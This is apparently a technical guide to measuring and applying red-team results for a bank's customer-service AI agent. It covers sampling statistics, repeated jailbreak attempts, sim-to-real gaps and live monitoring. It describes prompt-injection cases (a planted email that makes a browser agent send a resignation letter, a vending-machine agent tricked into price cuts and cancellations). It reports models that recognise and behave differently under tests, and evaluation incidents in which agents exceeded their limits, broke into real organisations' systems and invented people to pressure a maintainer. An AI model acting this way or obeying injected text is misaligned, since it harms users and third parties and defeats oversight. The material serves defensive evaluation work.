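Suppose the bank has time for 200 human reviews, and only the judge has scored the conversations. The judge flagged 46 and passed 1,154. Nearly one in four flagged conversations contains a violation, compared with about one in a thousand of those it passed. Reviewers should start with the flagged conversations to find as many violations as possible.

To estimate the total number of violations, the bank can use a standard formula from survey sampling. The number of reviews in each group should be proportional to N × √(q(1 − q)), where N is the size of the group and q is the share of violations in it. The result is about 20 for the flagged group and 37 for the passed group, so about 69 of the 200 reviews should go to flagged conversations. Only 46 conversations were flagged, so reviewers should read them all and use the other 154 reviews on a random sample of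 passed conversations.

If the reviewers are right, reading every flagged conversation shows how many flags were false alarms, so the bank no longer has to estimate the judge's specificity. Only the number of missed violations remains uncertain. If the 154 passed conversations that reviewers read are all clean, the bank can be 95% confident that the judge missed no more than about 20 violations. Adding the 11 confirmed violations gives a total between 11 and 31, or 0.9% to 2.6% of the campaign. The range is wide because each reviewed pass represents about 7.5 passed conversations, so finding one violation among them would raise the estimated total from 11 to between 18 and 19.

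If reviewers read a larger share of the conversations from scenarios where the judge is weakest, the bank has to weight the results. Suppose 90 of the passed conversations come from scenarios about pressure to pay, and reviewers read 60 of those and 94 of the other 1,064. A violation in the first group would count as 1.5 violations (90/60) and one in the second as about 11.3 (1,064/94). Without these weights, the estimate would give too much influence to violations from the scenarios where reviewers read the largest share of conversations.

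With only 60 reviews, the bank can't both read every flagged conversation and estimate what the judge missed as precisely as possible. The formula would assign 21 reviews to flagged conversations and 39 to passes, leaving more than half the flags unread. The bank should read all 46 flagged conversations, since any of them could be a critical finding, and accept a less precise estimate.

### Attackers who choose their target and keep trying

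Even a precise failure rate describes only the attacks in the campaign. Chouldechova and colleagues treat an attack success rate as an estimate for a stated threat model, which specifies what counts as success, how often each goal appears, and what the attacker knows and can do. The bank's campaign gives all 40 scenarios equal weight, so adding 40 scenarios that the agent always resists would lower the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, even though the agent would be no safer.

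Real attackers have no reason to spread their attempts evenly across scenarios. The 12 violations might all come from the 30 conversations in one scenario, and an attacker who found that weakness would then succeed about 40% of the time.

Repeated attempts also raise the risk. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, 50 attempts have about a 64% chance of producing at least one success. Even a failure rate of 0.25%, the upper bound after 1,200 clean and independent conversations, would give an attacker about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. Crucible's results also show this effect, since only 2% of attempts succeeded but users solved nearly half the challenges they tried.

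Chouldechova and colleagues tested the effect of repetition alone on Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model. They sent each of 160 requests 50 times, without a jailbreak technique and with a setting that made the responses more random. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study of the same model had reported 31% with one response per request and 88% with its most successful jailbreak. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but repetition seems to have done nearly as well as an elaborate technique.

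As CAISI's hijacking tests showed, the calculation for independent attempts can also overestimate the risk. Suppose attacks succeed 20% of the time in one scenario out of ten and never in the others, which gives an average of 2%. An attacker who makes 50 attempts at one randomly chosen scenario has only about a 10% chance of success. An attacker who switches scenarios after a few failed attempts will do much better, and one who learns from each refusal may too.

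### Forecasting failures the test didn't see

The 3/n rule uses only the fact that every conversation passed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information by measuring each attack query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a harmful output when run. A query that fails once may succeed in 1% of repeated runs. If each of n queries runs once, the chance of at least one harmful output is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where p₁ to pₙ are the queries' elicitation probabilities.

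A small test probably won't include the most dangerous queries in a larger set. Jones and colleagues therefore take the ten highest probabilities in the test and transform them so that they should lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries. They extend the line to predict the highest probability in a much larger set.

They tested this mainly on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. The predicted highest probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. When they used 1,000 queries to forecast the chance of at least one harmful output in up to 500,000 queries, the average error was a factor of about 20. Such forecasts are too imprecise to certify an agent as safe, but the bank could use them to see that a clean test was close to failing.

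To use this method, the bank would have to run each attack many times. Running each of its 1,200 conversations 100 times would take 120,000 runs, about as many as a bound of 0.1% per scenario requires. The bank would also need a scorer with almost no false alarms. Its judge would score an attack that never worked as successful 3% of the time, so a deterministic check would be a better choice.

Jones and colleagues assume that the larger set contains the same kinds of queries as the test, and that attackers don't adapt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for unseen queries, but many of those queries may have been paraphrases of ones in the test. The data contained 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, and the experiment randomly assigned 30% of these to the test and 70% to the simulated deployment. If it assigned each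 paraphrase separately, nearly every request would have appeared in both sets. Qiu found a similar overlap in his own first analysis and redid the analysis with all versions of a question kept together. The bank should likewise hold out whole scenarios when it checks a forecast.

### What a manual finding adds

Chouldechova and colleagues describe some red teaming as an "existence proof", which produces examples of bad behaviour without measuring how common it is. The tester's second-customer call, for example, proves that a verified caller can obtain someone else's balance. For a hard invariant, one such example is enough to reject the claim that the agent never breaks it, however many simulated conversations passed.

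The tester's success rate can't show how often this would happen. Suppose the attack worked on the twentieth try. The tester changed the approach after each refusal and stopped after succeeding, so one in twenty partly measures the tester's skill and patience. Adding those 20 conversations to the 1,200 would make the campaign's failure rate harder to interpret. The 3/n rule doesn't apply to 20 failed manual attempts either, because they aren't a random sample of any defined set of attacks.

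To measure how often the failure occurs, the bank has to turn the finding into a scenario and run it repeatedly under fixed conditions. If the agent reads out the second customer's balance in 12 of 30 new conversations, the observed failure rate for that scenario is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 23% to 59% if the conversations are independent. The bank should report this rate separately from the original campaign's because it chose the scenario after learning that the attack worked.

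## How far test results carry over to live use

The failure rates in the last section come from simulated conversations. They apply to real calls only if simulated callers behave roughly as real ones do and the agent treats both alike. Researchers have found problems with both assumptions.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Two studies from 2026 replaced tau-bench's simulated customer with people and kept the agent the same. The larger one, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues), had 451 people play the customer across 165 airline and retail tasks, and ran 31 language models in the same role. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, completed 63.6% of tasks with people. With most of the general-purpose simulators it completed more, up to 77.8%.

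The simulators made the agent's job easier. They tended to volunteer names and order numbers at the start, while people often waited for the agent to ask. GPT-4o, one of the simulators, also wrote very differently from the human participants:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o as customer |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Contain a polite expression | 15.3% | 49.0% |
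| Express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Better instructions didn't close the gap between an agent's success rates with simulated and real users. On 50 tasks, Zhou, Sun and colleagues told a simulator to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration. It became less polite, but the gap, averaged across levels of task difficulty, grew from 18 to 29 percentage points. The agent had lower success rates with four models trained specifically to imitate people than with real people, apparently because the models followed their role instructions poorly. For example, one sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as the customer service agent.

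*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an older agent model, GPT-4o, with a simulated customer and with people recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. It used 18 retail tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, ranging from tasks the agent never completed in five runs with the simulated customer to tasks it always completed. This selection set the agent's average success rate with the simulated customer at 50%. Its success rate with US participants was 45.2%.

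That difference is small because larger ones in opposite directions partly cancel out. On tasks that had failed in every simulated run, the agent succeeded with US participants 30.8% of the time. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time. The first result is partly due to how the researchers picked the tasks, because a task can fail all five simulated runs through bad luck. New simulated runs would probably have scored above 0% too. Luck does not explain the second result well. The simulated average over all retail tasks was about 68%, so rerunning the 60% tasks in simulation should have raised their score, if anything. With only three tasks per level, though, one unusual task could change these results a lot.

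The simulator also represented some customers better than others. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with US speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). It called the right tool with the wrong details in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2% for Standard American English speakers and 32.2% for simulated customers. For the bank, a wrong detail could be someone else's account number, so an honest caller whose phrasing the agent misreads might cause a violation that no simulated attacker had caused.

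Neither study included an attacker, so we don't know whether simulation makes agents look more or less resistant to attack than they are in live use. If simulated attackers are as polite and forthcoming as these simulated customers, they may be easier to refuse than a real con artist who gives short answers and gets angry. But simulated attackers such as CRAFT may have the operator's full policy, which few real callers have.

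Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend running most tests with simulators and having people complete a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks. The bank could ask staff who haven't seen the simulated conversations to play the false supervisor in 36 calls. If the agent gives in to them much more often than to the simulator, the simulated rate is too low.

### From a copy to the live agent

Testers often attack a copy of the agent instead of the live one, so the target may be unrealistic as well. OpenAI tried moving from a copy to the live agent with a vending machine in its office, run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. It gave GPT-Red, its trained attacker, a description of the system and a simulated agent that closely mirrored the real one. GPT-Red could send attacks to the copy, watch its tool calls and revise the attacks.

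It then attacked the production agent and achieved all three of its goals. It got an expensive item reduced to the minimum price of 50 cents, made the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelled another customer's order.

An attack developed on a copy of an agent can work on the live agent. This suggests that secrecy is a weak defence, since anyone who can build a good enough copy can practise on it without alerting the operator.

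One success isn't enough to estimate a transfer rate. OpenAI doesn't report how many attacks worked on the copy and then failed on the machine, or how many attempts the live attack took. The copy was also unusually close to the original. More importantly for a bank whose copy has passed its tests, the experiment provides no evidence about weaknesses that exist only in the live agent.

After running its campaign on a copy with invented accounts, the bank can look for both kinds of difference by repeating each successful attack a few times on the live agent, using accounts that the bank owns. It should also repeat a random sample of the failed attacks, because some may succeed on the live agent, which would show that the copy is more secure than the live agent.

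### A test that changed a product

OpenAI's Atlas browser agent reads web pages and email and acts on the user's behalf. To find prompt injections against it, OpenAI trained an attacker that can test a draft injection in a simulator. The simulator runs the browser agent against the draft and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft, and can repeat this several times before it settles on a final version.

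In one attack found this way, an email in the user's inbox contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and sent the letter.

In December 2025, OpenAI announced a security update in response to a new class of attacks that its automated attacker had found. It trained a new version of the browser agent's model against such attacks, released it to all Atlas users, and strengthened the safeguards around the model. OpenAI says attack traces can also reveal ways to improve monitoring and the safety instructions the model receives.

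The tests led to a change in a deployed product, but it is less clear how much safer the change made users, because OpenAI's announcement gives no success rates from before and after the update. OpenAI also says that some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports. Criminals may still have used them, since they have no reason to report them.

### What changes after the test

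A test result describes one version of the agent, and operators change their agents often. An old result can be too pessimistic about a new model. According to OpenAI, the success rate of attacks that imitate a model's private reasoning reached 95% or more against GPT-5.1 but was below 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol. A new model can also have its own weaknesses. The attacks that Jain and colleagues saved mostly failed against other models, so when the bank changes models, it needs its simulated attacker to develop new ones.

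New tools change what an attack can achieve. Suppose the bank lets its agent update a customer's phone number. A caller who could only learn a customer's balance before might now redirect the bank's security codes to his own phone. The old campaign has no scenario for this attack, and the old deterministic checks don't cover the new tool.

Real data is messier than test data. It includes joint accounts, customers with the same name, and payment references written by strangers. If the payment references in the test database are all blank, the campaign can't show whether the agent would obey an instruction written in one.

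OpenAI expects attackers to keep adapting and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve prompt injection. It plans to add techniques it sees in real attacks to its automated testing. A bank could likewise turn the new cover stories its fraud team already hears about into test scenarios.

### Models that recognise a test

Even if nothing changes after the test, an agent may behave differently in live use because its model can tell the two situations apart. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts from a suite of 746 as tests or real use. It measured success by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and the newest model in each commercial family did best. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning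 to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the level of US models within months, so operators can't avoid the problem by choosing one.

In these experiments, researchers ask the model directly whether it is being tested. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility while working. It may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so searching traces for remarks about being tested is not enough. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions.

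Whether agents behave differently when they recognise a test seems to depend on the model and the task. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a different result for a more recent model, Anthropic's Fable 5.2. In a task that tempts agents to cheat, peralice added one line telling the agent that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of runs instead of 34%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one artificial task, and peralice calls it tentative.

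In its system card for the related Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reports that 43% of audit transcripts showed internal signs of test awareness linked to a concrete choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

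Recognising a test can make an agent behave worse. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November study by two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. They compared how six models behaved in a test of whether agents respect warnings and in similar situations from real coding sessions. Every model did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

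The models' success depended heavily on how they interpreted the test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly identified that they should respect the warnings, but in only 22.8% when they took the exercise for a test of resistance to prompt injection, presumably because they treated a genuine warning as an attack. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately.

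In the bank's prompt injection tests, the same suspicion would be correct. An agent that notices a test and looks out for injections as a result could appear more secure than it is with customers. Hsu and Arnesen didn't test this, but the bank could run each scenario in two versions, one as realistic as possible and one that tells the agent it is a test, and compare the violations found by its deterministic checks. A large difference would mean that the agent's behaviour depends on whether it thinks it is being tested. A small one would be only mildly reassuring, since the agent may have recognised both versions as tests.

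The bank can also remove some of the clues that tell a model it is being tested. According to Infobae, OpenAI says models notice synthetic data, contrived obstacles and inconsistent tool results, even in simulations built from real conversations. A model could recognize a test if an account's balance changed between two lookups for no reason.

### When testing does harm

A test can also affect people outside it. The clearest recent cases come from cyber evaluations, where agents had to break into simulated systems and the testers had switched off some safeguards. The rates in these evaluations therefore don't apply to a customer-service agent, but the mistakes in managing the tests are relevant to any red team.

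AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, covers 122 runs in which seven models were deliberately given internet access. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm. In some runs, an error in the instructions had led the agent to conclude that the task had no permitted solution.

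Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which agents weren't supposed to have internet access. The agents were told in their instructions that they had none, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside evaluation company had left a connection open. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. In four of the six, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. The earliest incidents happened in April, and Anthropic discovered them in late July.

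The bank's first precaution is to own everything the test touches, including the accounts, phone numbers, email addresses and payees. Otherwise, an invented customer may share a phone number with a real one. In its account of the vending machine, OpenAI does not say whether the order GPT-Red cancelled belonged to a real customer. A bank should settle that kind of question before it tests a live system.

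Before the first conversation, someone should try to reach the real payment system from inside the test environment to check that the two are isolated. Telling the agent that payments are simulated doesn't prevent it from making real ones. If an outside company runs part of the test, both parties should agree in writing who makes this check. The simulated attacker needs no tools because it only sends messages.

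Finally, the bank needs a rule for stopping the test while it is running. AISI ended all its runs within an hour of a security alert, but the unsanctioned activity had begun as early as three days before. A program could halt the campaign as soon as a tool call refers to an account that isn't on the test list, and a named member of staff could decide when to restart it.

### Scoring live conversations

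Once the agent is in service, the bank can run its deterministic checks and judge models on the traces of real calls. This needs little new code if the live system records the same events in the same format. The bank can run the deterministic checks on every conversation, and the check for its main invariant would flag a real second-customer call just as it flagged the tester's.

The judge is harder to reuse because violations are probably much rarer among ordinary callers than in the tests. Suppose the agent handles 100,000 calls a month, 50 of which contain a violation, and the judge still has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. It would catch 45 violations and raise about 3,000 false alarms, so about one flag in 68 would be correct. The bank could limit the judge to riskier calls, such as those where the caller claims authority or fails an identity check. It should also have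 staff label a sample of live conversations, since the judge's error rates may differ for callers who write or speak differently from the simulated ones.

Failures in live use can improve the tests. OpenAI says, in a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi, that it monitored internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods and found unwanted behaviour that its existing tests had missed. It paused access to the model and built new tests from the failures. OpenAI reports that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in production.

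The bank can also test a new version of its agent on old calls by removing the agent's last reply and having the new version write a replacement. This keeps the customer's real wording, but the earlier replies still come from the old version. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still affected how test-like a conversation seemed after they regenerated its last nine messages.

The bank can't directly compare the failure rate in its logs with the one from its test campaign, because nobody knows how many of the 100,000 callers were attackers. A month without violations could mean that the agent resisted attacks or that hardly anyone tried. A fairer comparison would take live calls that resemble one test scenario, such as calls from people who say they are supervisors, and check whether the agent treats them as it did in the test.

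Some failures leave no sign in the trace. If a thief answers every identity question correctly, the check returns a match, the balance lookup follows as it should, and both scorers pass the call. The bank may learn of the fraud from the real customer weeks later, or it may never find out.

Complaints and satisfaction surveys are weak substitutes for a scorer. Zhou, Sun and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had succeeded, and they said yes in 70.6% of the conversations that tau-bench's scoring program had marked as failures. The program may have been wrong in some of those cases, but customers also don't know all the rules, and someone who gets a refund that the policy forbids has no reason to complain.

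If staff read a random sample of 300 calls that passed and find nothing wrong, the 3/n rule still allows for a violation rate of up to 1%, or nearly 1,000 missed violations a month. That bound covers only violations that a careful reader could recognise from the trace, so it excludes calls in which a thief gives the right answers.
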